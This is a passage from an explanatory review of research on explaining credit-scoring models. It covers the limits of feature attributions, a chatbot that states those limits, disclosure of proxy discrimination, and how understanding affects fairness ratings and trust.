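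*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025), a position paper, describes the same risk in research with people. In one comparison, 20 users preferred generated narratives to plots of SHAP values, finding the narratives easier to understand and more informative. In another study, a conversational assistant that explained an AI's predictions increased engagement and trust, and users trusted the AI even when its predictions were wrong. The paper proposes that language models should challenge explanations as devil's advocates instead of only translating them. For the refused loan, one such challenge might be whether the score accounts for debts the applicant is about to pay off.

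## Stating what an explanation does not show

Feature attributions don't show whether a higher value for a feature would have helped a refused applicant, however clear the bars and accompanying text are. An applicant who sees a negative bar beside a feature may still conclude that it would. Two studies led by Yueqing Xuan tested whether people notice such limits. In the first, most people answered questions that could not be settled from the explanation, often with too much confidence. In the second, a chatbot that stated an explanation's limits helped people recognise these questions. It worked better still when it also supplied a suitable second explanation.

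### One attribution, two directions

On the invented bank's chart, debts and income both have negative bars, although the applicant would have to lower their debts and raise their income. A reader who knows that the model is a weighted sum can work out these directions, because a negative bar for a below-average income means that income has a positive weight. This reasoning fails with a more complex model.

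Suppose the bank's model also awards points for the number of loans a person has had, and that one, two and three past loans are equally common. The applicant has had two. The table shows two ways the model might award the points.

| Past loans | Points in model A | Points in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 26 |
| 2 (the applicant) | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Feature attribution (4 − 10) | −6 | −6 |

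If the points for past loans are added to the rest of the score, SHAP gives past loans an attribution of −6 in both models. Yet a third loan would raise the applicant's score by 22 points in model A and lower it by 4 in model B. The attribution doesn't show this difference, and knowing the average number of loans doesn't help, because the applicant's two loans are exactly average.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own effect. For any such method and any class of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, there are pairs of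 models that share an attribution even though, near the applicant's value, one model's prediction rises as the feature increases and the other's falls. This is possible because the attribution also depends on what the model predicts for very different applicants, and differences in those predictions can offset the opposite behaviour near this applicant.

For the same reason, an attribution of zero doesn't mean that a feature has no effect. An applicant whose past loans earned exactly the average number of points would get a bar of zero, even if one more loan would change the score a great deal. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers mistakenly took attributions close to zero to mean that certain rules about who could join a trial had no effect on its survival results.

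The theorem is about what an attribution can guarantee, so it doesn't show that people who guess a direction are usually wrong. Someone with a poor payment record and a negative bar beside it will probably be right to think that paying on time would help. But they are relying on what they know about lending, not on the chart, and they may not notice the difference. The reliable way to find the direction is to run the model again with other values, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A ceteris-paribus profile shows the results of doing this for one feature.

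Trained researchers make the same kind of mistake. Sarpong and Commey found published papers claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports that 75.4% of sampled business research papers using SHAP or LIME inferred the direction of a feature's influence from its attributions. Many of these conclusions were about the real world, which goes even further beyond what an attribution supports.

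### The clearest charts and the most errors

The disease-risk experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues used four types of explanation: a display of the model's internal structure, a decision surface (a map of the model's prediction for each combination of feature values), feature attributions and counterfactuals. The table gives the share of people who correctly judged the statement that each explanation settled and the one it left open.

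| Explanation | Statement it settled | Statement it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 0.85 | about 0.24 |
| Feature attributions | 0.68 | about 0.20 |
| Counterfactual | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Model structure | 0.50 | about 0.27 |

The paper prints only one score for the open statements, 0.39, and plots the others, so the approximate values here come from its regression coefficients. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score 0.33, and people scored higher than that only with the counterfactual. They were worst at recognising the limits of decision surfaces and feature attributions, the two types they understood best.

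People chose "impossible to infer" for an average of only 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four. The scores in the table imply that about 1.1 of those choices were right and 0.8 were wrong. People therefore chose this answer for 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, which suggests that they could barely tell the two kinds of statement apart.

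With the easier explanations, people's confidence generally matched their accuracy on the settled statements, but they were overconfident when they read too much into an explanation. A lender that asked customers how sure they were that they understood a chart would therefore miss many of these mistakes.

The ranking of the four explanations is less certain than the general problem. Each score comes from about 200 answers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.39 and 0.20. But each explanation had only one open statement, and some statements may have been more tempting than others. To show that clear charts cause over-interpretation, an experiment would need several statements for each chart, or a clearer and a less clear version of the same chart.

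Such an experiment would help judge the value of printed labels. The "+0.07" that Kaufman and colleagues printed for a 55-year-old loan applicant might lead a reader to think that getting older would improve the applicant's chances. Their comprehension questions would not have detected this mistake.

### Why a second chart didn't correct mistakes

For the *Explanation Navigator* study, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. A neural network had given an applicant called Alex 31 points out of 100, and he needed 50 for an increase in his credit limit. Participants looked at feature attributions, a counterfactual and ceteris-paribus profiles one at a time, and tried to answer four questions from each while explaining their reasoning aloud. The table shows how many people reached an answer that the explanation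 could not support.

| Question | Feature attributions | Counterfactual | Ceteris-paribus profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | Can answer | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did a feature's current value count for or against Alex? | Can answer | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would raising a feature raise or lower the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Can answer |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 of 9 | Can answer | Can answer |

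Participants generally read the displayed information correctly. When they wanted information that wasn't displayed, they made up a plausible rule about how the chart worked and used it to get an answer. One participant reasoned from the negative attributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them". All nine participants also assumed that the slopes of Alex's curves would apply to other applicants, which is true of a weighted sum but not necessarily of a neural network.

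The researchers call such explanations "leaky", after a term from software engineering. A program can hide its complicated workings behind a simple interface, but users sometimes need to know about those workings to use the program correctly. An attribution chart works well for finding out what counted against Alex. But to work out what Alex should do next, a reader needs to know that the bars compare Alex with an average applicant, which the chart doesn't show.

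Participants then saw all three explanations, which together could answer every question, but they tended to stick to the one they had found most intuitive. One person had ranked the features by their curves, noticed that the attributions seemed to agree, and took this as proof that curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the attributions and ignored them.

Finally, participants questioned a chatbot that replied with whichever explanation suited the question. Its answers gave them the right information but didn't say why their original chart couldn't provide it, and many kept their old interpretation. After reading about attributions, one person still thought the features in a counterfactual must be the most important. Another wanted to keep using the curves to rank features because the curves also showed what would happen if something changed.

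The interviews are good evidence of how people reason, but weaker evidence that extra explanations don't help. The paper gives examples of mistakes that persisted but doesn't count how many were corrected. Participants had also stated an answer aloud before they saw anything else, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

### The four steps of the Explanation Navigator

Research on teaching offers a way to deal with stubborn misconceptions. Giving students the correct information often leaves the misconception in place. A refutation text, which names the mistaken idea, explains why it is wrong and supplies the correct one, tends to work better. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi built a chatbot on this principle. Suppose the refused loan applicant is looking at the bank's bar chart and asks whether a higher income would help. The chatbot would take four steps:

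1. It identifies what the applicant wants to know, in this case how the score would change with income.
2. It compares this with a stored description of the chart on the screen, which covers the chart's purpose, how it was made and what it cannot show.
3. If the chart can't answer the question, it explains why. Here, the bars compare the applicant with an average applicant, so they explain the current score without predicting the effect of a change.
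4. It shows an explanation that can answer the question, such as the profile for income, and says why this one is suitable.

If the chart on the screen can answer the question, the chatbot uses it and skips the last two steps. It never lists all of a chart's limits at once, because the reader would then have to work out which ones mattered.

A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and writes the replies. Ordinary programs calculate the charts' values, so the model cannot invent them, but it can still misinterpret a question. It chose the right tool for 83 of 100 sampled questions.

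### What stating the limits changed

The researchers tested the chatbot online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Half saw feature attributions and half saw ceteris-paribus profiles. Within each half, one group had only the explanation, another also had a version of the chatbot that stopped after step three, and the third had the full Explanation Navigator. Each of the six groups had 51 to 54 people.

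Participants first studied the explanations for two sample applicants, with the chatbot if they had one. Then, without the chatbot, they answered five questions about each of two new applicants. The questions were like those in the interviews, plus one about whether a pattern held for other applicants. Every question had a "cannot tell from this explanation" option, which was correct for six of the ten.

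| Group | Attributions: questions the chart could answer | Attributions: questions it could not | Profiles: questions they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits stated | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits stated, then a second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Out-of-scope recognition, the share of "cannot tell" questions that people answered correctly, rose for both charts when the chatbot stated limits, and rose again when it also gave a second explanation. For attributions, the average rose from 1.7 of the six questions to 3.0 and then 3.9. For profiles, it rose from 1.0 to 2.1 and then 3.6. All of these increases were significant in an analysis that allowed for each person answering several questions. Even with the full chatbot, people gave unsupported answers to about a third of these questions for attributions and two fifths for profiles.

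The groups without a chatbot were given a short note on what their chart showed, and were told in the introduction that the quiz would test whether the chart gave enough information. Yet the attribution group's 28.7% was about what random guessing would produce. The note was evidently not enough to make people see what the chart left out.

The low score for profiles partly depends on how the researchers defined the right answer. They marked "cannot tell" as correct when they asked which two features had the biggest impact on the score. Someone who had taken Kaufman and colleagues' tutorial would have judged this from the swing of each profile, named two features and been marked wrong. Profiles don't show feature attributions, but "biggest impact" can reasonably mean something other than attribution. Using an attribution to predict the effect of a change involves no such ambiguity.

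### Extra time, practice and a missing group

People with a chatbot had more practice and spent more time on the study, about 16 minutes compared with 10 for the explanation-only groups. Conversations with the chatbot account for nearly all of the difference. The chatbot users were also instructed to find out what the explanation could and could not provide.

Participants using the chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant, and some of the suggested questions were very similar to those in the test. For example, they could ask whether improving the applicant's on-time payment rate would increase the score, and in the test they had to predict whether the score would rise or fall if a feature increased. Part of their gain over the explanation-only groups may therefore have come from practising for the test. A fairer comparison group would have spent the same time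 on the same questions with a chatbot that never mentioned the explanation's limits.

The comparison between the two chatbots is more reliable because both groups had the same instructions and minimum number of questions, and those with the full version spent only one minute longer in conversation. Their extra 16 points for attributions and 26 for profiles probably came from the second explanation. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi suggest that it gave people a contrast, since someone who has seen a chart that does show the effect of raising income can more easily recognise that the first one doesn't.

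This comparison can't show whether stating the limit was necessary, because no group received a second explanation without it. The researchers left out such a group because a second explanation alone had failed in the interviews. But the online participants hadn't been asked to defend an answer before using the chatbot, so they had less reason to resist the new information. A second chart alone might have worked better for them than for the nine interviewees.

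The experiment also did not test a printed warning. People learned about each limit in reply to their own questions, when it was relevant. A fixed sentence under a chart, such as "These bars do not show what would happen if your income changed", would take much less effort to provide, but readers could easily skip it.

The chatbot might also have less effect if using it were voluntary. Participants had to ask ten questions and asked only slightly more, 11.4 or 12.1 on average. More than three quarters of their questions went beyond what the chart could answer, but participants could click on suggestions designed to explore the chart's limits, so they might ask such questions less often unprompted. In ordinary use, someone who wrongly believes that a bar chart already shows them what to change has little reason to ask anything.

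### Learning to answer "cannot tell"

Scores rose on the questions that the chart could answer, which suggests that participants did not just learn to choose "cannot tell" more often. The chatbots may have encouraged that habit by repeatedly telling people that their chart could not answer a question. The habit would have improved recognition of out-of-scope questions without any better understanding of the chart, but it would also have lowered scores on the answerable questions.

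A rough calculation shows how large the fall should have been. Suppose people with the full chatbot answered like the explanation-only group, except that they switched a random share $q$ of their other answers to "cannot tell". For attributions, raising recognition from 28.7% to 65.7% would require

$$1-(1-0.287)(1-q)=0.657, \quad \text{so } q \approx 0.52.$$

The same switching would have cut correct answers to the other questions by about half, from 67.6% to 33%, but the actual score was 80.4%. When the chatbot only stated limits, the predicted score was 48% and the actual score was 79.2%. A general habit of answering "cannot tell" therefore can't explain either result.

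A few people could still have answered "cannot tell" every time while the rest did well. They would have got every answerable question wrong, so they could make up at most a fifth of either chatbot group. At that maximum, the other people with the full chatbot would still have recognised about 57% of the unanswerable questions, twice the explanation-only score. The others whose chatbot only stated limits would have recognised about 37%, so most of that group's gain would disappear. The paper doesn't report how often people wrongly chose "cannot tell", which would show whether anyone did this.

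For profiles, the paper gives only the full chatbot's gain of 13.4 points on answerable questions. The overall scores imply about 76% on these questions for the explanation alone, 72% with stated limits and 89% with the full chatbot. The 72% might mean that stating limits alone made people slightly too cautious. But the researchers write that both chatbots helped people interpret the information in the charts, and the overall scores may contain errors, since two of the three for attributions don't match the separate results they are supposed to combine. The paper gives 49.3% for the explanation alone and 76.0% for the full chatbot, while the separate results imply 44.3% and 71.6%.

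The rise on answerable questions also doesn't prove that people understood why the limits exist. The chatbots answered these questions too, so practice could have raised the scores and hidden a small loss from excessive caution. The test also used the same five kinds of question for both applicants, so people could do well by remembering which kinds they could answer from their chart (two of the five, for attributions). That helps them read that chart, but it might not help with an unfamiliar question or another type of explanation. Testing people on new kinds of question a week later would show how much they had understood.

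### How people rated the explanations

Knowing an explanation's limits can make it seem less adequate. People whose chatbot only stated the limits of attributions rated the chart as less detailed than people who had no chatbot (p < 0.05), although everyone saw the same type of chart. People with the full chatbot rated the chart as significantly more detailed than people whose chatbot only stated limits. The ratings did not differ significantly for profiles. Neither chatbot significantly changed how easy people found the explanations to understand, but people rated the full chatbot as more helpful than the one that only stated limits.

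Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi did not measure trust or judgements of fairness. The ratings of detail were about the explanation, and someone can find a chart inadequate without thinking less of the model. An applicant learns from a stated limit what the chart leaves out, but gets no new reason to think the decision was wrong. They could get one from learning that the model is biased, or that one of its features stands in for sex.

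## Disclosing that a feature stands in for a protected group

Someone can read an attribution chart correctly and still not realise that the model is biased against women, because the bias may work through another feature, such as the college an applicant attended. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) found that participants rated the model as less fair after learning about such a link. If they could also see explanations, their own lending decisions became fairer, but this did little more than undo the harm that the explanations had caused.

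### Direct and indirect bias

A model has a direct bias if it uses a protected feature, such as sex or race, to one group's disadvantage. It has an indirect bias if the disadvantage comes through a proxy feature, which is not protected but correlates with one that is. For example, an American zip code can stand in for race, and the length of a credit history can stand in for age. US lending law covers both kinds of bias. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), it recognises disparate treatment, where a lender uses protected attributes to make decisions, and disparate impact, where a process that looks neutral produces disproportionate outcomes for different groups.

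Suppose the invented bank deletes gender from its records and adds each applicant's college. If women in those records repaid late more often than men, a model trained on the records may learn to deduct points for attending a women's college. A refused applicant's chart might then show a bar labelled "college −12". The bar shows the direction and size of the effect, but readers can see the gender bias only if they know that the college is for women and suspect that the model treats other women's colleges the same way. A list of the women's colleges would inform readers who didn't know them and save the rest some work.

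The bank also has to find its proxies before it can disclose them. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes a method for this, and notes that lenders often sort features into low, medium and high risk without a clear way to set thresholds that suit different demographic groups. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives a stricter, formal test. An explanation counts as a factor of proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected feature but everyone it applies to has the same value of that feature. "Attended this college and spends over 30% of income on debts" would count if only women met both conditions. The bank could check this against its records, but an applicant could not check it from a chart. If even one man met both conditions, the explanation would no longer count, even though the college would still be a strong proxy.

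### Demographic parity and the 80% rule

Goyal and colleagues measured the fairness of decisions by demographic parity, calculated as a ratio of approval rates. In their experiment, the model approved 40% of women and 60% of men:

$$\text{parity} = \frac{\text{share of women approved}}{\text{share of men approved}} = \frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.67$$

A ratio of 1 means that men and women were approved at equal rates, and a ratio above 1 means that women were approved more often. Under the 80% rule, from US hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The model approved 60% of men, so it needed to approve at least 48% of women to pass. It failed, but its bias was much milder than that of the loan model in Kaufman and colleagues' surveys, which had a ratio of about 0.06.

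The ratio doesn't account for whether the people approved would have repaid. It is also a coarse measure of one person's decisions, because each participant judged only five women and five men per round. For someone who approved three men, approving three women instead of two would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 1. Averages across many participants are more informative.

### The experiment with women's colleges

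Goyal and colleagues started with about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, a lending website. The data didn't include gender, which US lenders aren't allowed to consider. The researchers assigned each borrower a gender so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They also gave each borrower a college, either mixed or women-only, that fitted the assigned gender. All were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so prestige was not an obvious reason to prefer one. Models trained on this data learned to favour men, directly or through the colleges.

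The 350 participants, recruited online in the US, each judged ten loan applicants in a first round and ten in a second. They saw the model's prediction and five ordinary facts, such as the loan amount and the applicant's occupation. Some also saw the applicant's gender and others saw the applicant's college, but nobody saw both. A group of 206 participants saw a bar chart of how each feature had affected the prediction, and the other 144 saw no explanation. Participants said whether they thought each applicant would repay on time, and the researchers counted a yes as approval.

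After each round, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the system was fair across genders. Between the rounds, everyone learned the model's approval rates for men and women and read that decision makers should follow the 80% rule. Some of those who saw colleges also got a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others who saw colleges got a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies, with zip code and race as the example, so their disclosure covered slightly more than the bias alone.

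The table gives the estimated changes. The first two rows compare people with and without explanations in the first round, and the other rows compare the same people before and after the disclosure. Because they ran many tests, Goyal and colleagues used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. This lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0175. Asterisks mark results that met the lower threshold.

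| What changed | Feature shown | Fairness rating | Parity of people's decisions | Women approved, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation added | Gender | −0.89* | −0.13* | −13* |
| Explanation added | College | +0.11 | −0.10* | −7* |
| Bias disclosed, no explanation | Gender | −0.29 | +0.09 | +6 |
| Bias disclosed, no explanation | College | −0.21 | +0.04 | +3 |
| Bias and college link disclosed, no explanation | College | −0.42* | +0.06 | +8 |
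| Bias disclosed, with explanation | Gender | −0.01 | +0.09 | +8* |
| Bias disclosed, with explanation | College | −0.43* | +0.10* | +7* |
| Bias and college link disclosed, with explanation | College | −0.66* | +0.16* | +10* |

### Noticing bias and following it anyway

Explanations exposed the direct bias but not the indirect one. People who saw a bar for gender rated the model almost a point less fair than people who saw the applicant's gender without a chart. A bar for the college made no significant difference. The gap between these two effects is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

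Yet both charts made people's own decisions less fair, because people approved fewer women and about as many men. With the gender chart, women's approval rate fell by 13 percentage points, an average of about two thirds of an approval per participant, out of a possible five. People still treated women better than the model did, so the explanations moved them only part of the way towards its bias.

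Explanations also made decisions more accurate, by four percentage points with gender and two with colleges. The researchers had assigned gender according to who repaid, so anyone who followed the bias would be right slightly more often. The gain therefore doesn't show that people were judging applicants better.

Participants' comments suggest how people came to accept the bias. Without explanations, some judged colleges by reputation, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". With explanations, some judged a college by its bar in the explanation and wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people to rationalise unfair predictions. In the gender groups, many people wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, but they could still find reasons in the other bars to agree with a refusal.

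### What the disclosures added

Without explanations, disclosing only the bias had no significant effect. But the drop in the fairness rating for the gender group would have been significant without the correction (p = 0.024), and all the estimates pointed towards greater awareness and fairer decisions. With only about 50 people in each of these groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Disclosing the link between colleges and gender as well lowered the fairness rating significantly but didn't make decisions significantly fairer.

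Disclosure had a larger effect on people who were given explanations. In the college groups, parity rose by 0.10 when people learned about the bias and by 0.16 when they also learned about the link. In the gender group, people approved more women, but the rise in parity did not meet the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.046). This group's fairness rating hardly changed, presumably because people had already seen the bias in the chart.

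A chart might make a disclosure more useful because it shows where the bias enters and how large it is. If the invented bank's applicant scored 43 with a college bar of −12, a reader could remove that bar, get 55 and approve the loan. Participants didn't always make this correction. Even after learning about the link, one switched from approving to refusing an applicant from a women's college because the chart had more negatives than positives, although the positives would have outweighed the negatives without the college. Some participants also struggled to remember which colleges were mixed.

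The gains in parity are smaller when the comparison is with people who had neither an explanation nor a disclosure. People who had an explanation and learned about both the bias and the link rated the model 0.46 points less fair than this group did (p < 0.001), but the parity of their decisions was only 0.03 higher (p = 0.31). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in parity was about −0.04 to 0.10, so there may have been a small benefit. For the gender group, the corresponding difference in parity was 0.01. Goyal and colleagues conclude that explanations and disclosures together help people to recognise bias but not to correct it.

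The scoring may have hidden some attempts at correction. Participants could answer "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreeing with the model. Many people who recognised the bias against women's colleges answered "neutral" or accepted the prediction of late repayment. So a participant who lost confidence in a refusal but wasn't ready to reverse it would not have changed the parity score.

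### Does naming the colleges matter?

The results are often significant with the college link and not without it, but that doesn't prove that naming the colleges made the difference. The published estimates allow a rough direct comparison. Among people without explanations, the fairness rating fell by 0.21 points more when the disclosure included the link, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2). Among those with explanations, it fell by 0.23 points more (p ≈ 0.09), and parity rose by 0.06 more (p ≈ 0.2).

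The link had a clearer effect on the reasons people gave. After each round, participants could tick unfairness to applicants of different genders as a reason for disagreeing with the model. Among participants who saw explanations, the share who ticked it rose by an estimated 22 percentage points when the disclosure included the link and by three when it didn't (p < 0.001). Learning which colleges were for women helped people connect the model's overall bias with particular decisions, though it is unclear how much it changed those decisions.

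In the first round, most participants in the college groups also had no basis for judging whether the system was fair across genders, because they hadn't seen any applicant's gender. The rating scale had a neutral option but no "cannot tell" option. Participants might have given a high rating because they had looked for bias and found none, or only because gender wasn't on the list of features.

### The fixed order of the rounds

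Every group that did a second round received a disclosure between the two rounds, so some of the change could have come from practice or tiredness. A more serious concern is that participants had new reasons to think about fairness. The questionnaire after the first round asked everyone about fairness across genders, and the disclosure told them what decision makers should do. A participant who approved another woman in the second round may have been following that instruction without understanding the model any better.

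General leniency can't explain the results, since approvals of men barely changed. But parity rose by between 0.04 and 0.16 in all six before-and-after comparisons in the table, which would also happen if the reminder about fairness had some effect on everyone. To separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of learning about the model, an experiment would need a group that answered the same questions about fairness and read about the 80% rule, but learned nothing about this model. The finding that explanations alone did harm is more secure, because it comes from comparing people in the first round, before anyone had mentioned fairness.

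### Fairness ratings depend on which features people see

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) showed that people can judge the same recommendations very differently depending on the features behind them. Its 600 participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from an AI. One group saw highlights from a model that used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". Another saw highlights from a model that used gendered words, both explicit ones such as "husband" and "wife" and proxies such as "dance" and "engineering". A third group saw no highlights.

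Both models gave the same recommendation for every biography, and all their errors matched the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers. Yet people who saw the gendered words gave the AI an average fairness rating of 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who saw the relevant words. This difference (d of about 1.1) is far larger than the change in perceived bias when Kaufman and colleagues printed feature effects on their loan charts. The different ratings are reasonable as judgements of procedure, since the questions were about how the AI reached its predictions. But they would be misleading as a measure of how each model's recommendations treated women, because the recommendations were identical.

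Participants also overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often with gendered highlights than with relevant ones, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas. This didn't improve their accuracy, which was between 57% and 59% in all three groups, when copying the AI every time would have scored 57%.

Without highlights, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men. Gendered highlights narrowed this gap from about 19 percentage points to 10. Participants became more willing to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one. Highlighting the relevant words widened the gap, because participants relied on the AI in ways that reinforced its stereotypes.

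This seems to conflict with the loan experiment, where a chart that exposed gender bias made decisions less fair. One possible reason, which neither experiment tested, is that the biography model used only gendered words, so the highlights gave people no good grounds for accepting its recommendations. The loan charts also had bars for features such as employment and loan size, which could make a biased refusal look justified.

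People who thought the AI was unfair overrode it more often, whether its recommendations were correct or incorrect. Those who gave it the lowest fairness ratings rejected 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest. Participants rated fairness only after the task, so some may have called the AI unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

### Saying that race changed the prediction

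Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, came closer to testing an outright statement of bias. They showed 160 people predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend, from a model that used race among other features. Each person saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- Influence explanations marked each characteristic with plus or minus signs to show how it affected the prediction.
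- Demographic explanations gave the share of past defendants with each characteristic who had reoffended.
- Sensitivity explanations listed single changes that would have reversed the prediction.
- Case explanations reported what had happened to identical or similar defendants.

For some defendants, changing race alone would have reversed the prediction. Readers could see this directly in a sensitivity explanation. An influence explanation showed a plus sign beside "African-American", and readers had to work out whether race had made the difference. The signs were too coarse for them to calculate this exactly, so the sensitivity explanation probably added information as well as making implicit information explicit.

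Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction, and gave lower ratings when race had decided the outcome (p < 0.001). This difference was larger with sensitivity explanations than with influence explanations (p = 0.02), though the overall test across the four kinds of explanation was not significant (p = 0.07). The half of participants who saw a model trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias rated its predictions as fairer (p = 0.03).

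The effect of sensitivity explanations also depended on people's views about using race to predict crime. The explanations lowered the fairness ratings of participants who thought this unfair, but not of the third who thought it fair or were neutral. Someone whose judgement doesn't change when a bias is stated may therefore have understood the statement and not objected to it. A comprehension question alongside the fairness rating would distinguish these people from those who didn't understand.

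The evidence for the role of opinion is fairly weak. Dodge and colleagues found the effect by starting with a complicated statistical model and removing terms that weren't significant, and the key result had a p-value of 0.05. Each combination of explanation and model had about 20 participants, of whom only six or seven would have considered using race fair or been neutral about it. Participants also gave their opinions about using race after seeing the explanations, which may have influenced their answers.

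### Feeling informed and judging a model fair

Someone can feel properly informed about an unfair decision. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) measured this feeling separately as informational fairness, meaning whether people think they have received adequate information about a decision and how it came about. They told 397 people about rejected loan applications and varied how much they explained. Each group saw what the previous group saw, plus something new.

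| Information given | Informational fairness, 1 to 5 | Felt they had enough information to judge fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The rejection only | 2.71 | 21% |
| Plus the applicant's details that the system used | 2.93 | 54% |
| Plus the order of their importance | 3.30 | 63% |
| Plus changes that would have led to approval | 3.68 | 78% |

Informational fairness rose from the first group to the last (d ≈ 0.9). Rated trustworthiness rose by less, from 3.01 to 3.51. The percentages in the last column are probably too high, because the researchers counted people who left the question blank as having enough information.

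These ratings don't show that people thought the lender's system treated applicants fairly. An explanation that revealed a serious bias should ideally raise ratings of informational fairness and lower people's opinion of the system. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl's earlier pilot with 58 people, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), measured both informational fairness and procedural fairness, which is how fair people thought the decision-making process was. Ratings of how understandable the explanation was correlated strongly with informational fairness (0.69) but only weakly with procedural fairness (0.23, not significant). Even so, the group with the most information gave the highest ratings for both kinds of fairness.

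Giving reasons can also make the decision itself seem fairer. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found this in three scenarios about decisions by public authorities, with 4,250 participants. An organisation that wants to look fair could therefore benefit from giving reasons, whether or not those reasons reveal a proxy.

The comments in the 2022 loan study show how a true statement about a protected feature can reassure people too much. Many participants objected to seeing gender among the features, and often assumed the lender was using it with bad intentions. When they learned that gender was the least important feature, many felt better about the process. But the features also included marital status and a co-applicant's income, which could act as proxies for gender, so gender's low rank couldn't rule out indirect bias.

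## Whether better understanding raises or lowers trust

Someone who learns that a loan model is biased has good reason to trust it less, but a clear explanation can also be reassuring. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, people who scored higher on factual questions about a loan model trusted it less. In Truss and colleagues' experiment with generated text, people who felt they understood a model better trusted it more. Both teams used mediation analysis to examine the link, but they measured understanding differently, and only the loan surveys used a model that the researchers knew to be biased.

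### How mediation analysis works

Suppose the invented bank sends half of its applicants a plain chart and the other half a chart with printed labels. It then tests everyone's understanding and asks how much they trust the model. The labels raise the average score by two correct answers. Among people who saw the same chart, trust is three points lower for each extra correct answer, so by improving understanding, the labels change trust by 2 × −3 = −6 points. The labels also make the bank seem more open, which adds four points of trust regardless of how much people understood. Overall, the labels lower trust by two points. Comparing only the two groups' average trust would show this small fall but not the two larger effects.

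Mediation analysis estimates these parts with two regressions. With $X$ as the starting variable (here, the labels), $M$ as the intermediate variable (understanding) and $Y$ as the outcome (trust), they are:

$$M = i_1 + aX + e_1$$

$$Y = i_2 + c'X + bM + e_2$$

The coefficient $a$ is the effect of the starting variable on the intermediate one. The coefficient $b$ is the change in the outcome associated with each extra unit of the intermediate variable, with the starting variable held constant. The product $ab$ is the indirect effect, and $c'$ is the direct effect, which covers every other route. The total effect is $c = c' + ab$, or 4 − 6 = −2 for the bank. The terms $i$ and $e$ are constants and random error.

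Researchers often use a bootstrap to estimate how precise the indirect effect is. They draw a new sample of the same size from their participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate $ab$. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval.

### Opposite results from two studies

The table shows both analyses. Each column has its own units, so the sizes are not comparable between studies.

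| | Six loan charts | Seven charts with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting variable | Score on factual questions | Whether the chart had text |
| Intermediate variable | Perceived bias | Perceived understanding |
| Effect on the intermediate variable ($a$) | +0.27 | +0.351 |
| Link from there to trust ($b$) | −2.35 | +0.682 |
| Indirect effect ($ab$) | −0.63 | +0.239 |
| Direct effect ($c'$) | +0.05 (p = 0.49) | +0.016 (p = 0.71) |
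| Total effect on trust | −0.58 | +0.255 |

In the loan surveys, people who scored ten points higher on comprehension perceived 2.7 points more bias on average, and that much more perceived bias was associated with 6.3 points less trust. Among people who perceived the same amount of bias, comprehension was not significantly associated with trust. The overall correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28, so comprehension accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust.

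In the experiment with added text, perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust. The indirect effect had a 95% confidence interval of 0.115 to 0.380. The result was similar in the earlier sample of 63 people, where the indirect effect was 0.254 out of a total effect of 0.299.

Kaufman and colleagues examined why people who understood more trusted less, while Truss and colleagues tested whether understanding explained the association between their text and higher trust. The conflicting results are therefore the total effect of understanding on trust in the loan surveys (−0.58) and the link from perceived understanding to trust in the text experiment (+0.682).

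### What could explain the difference

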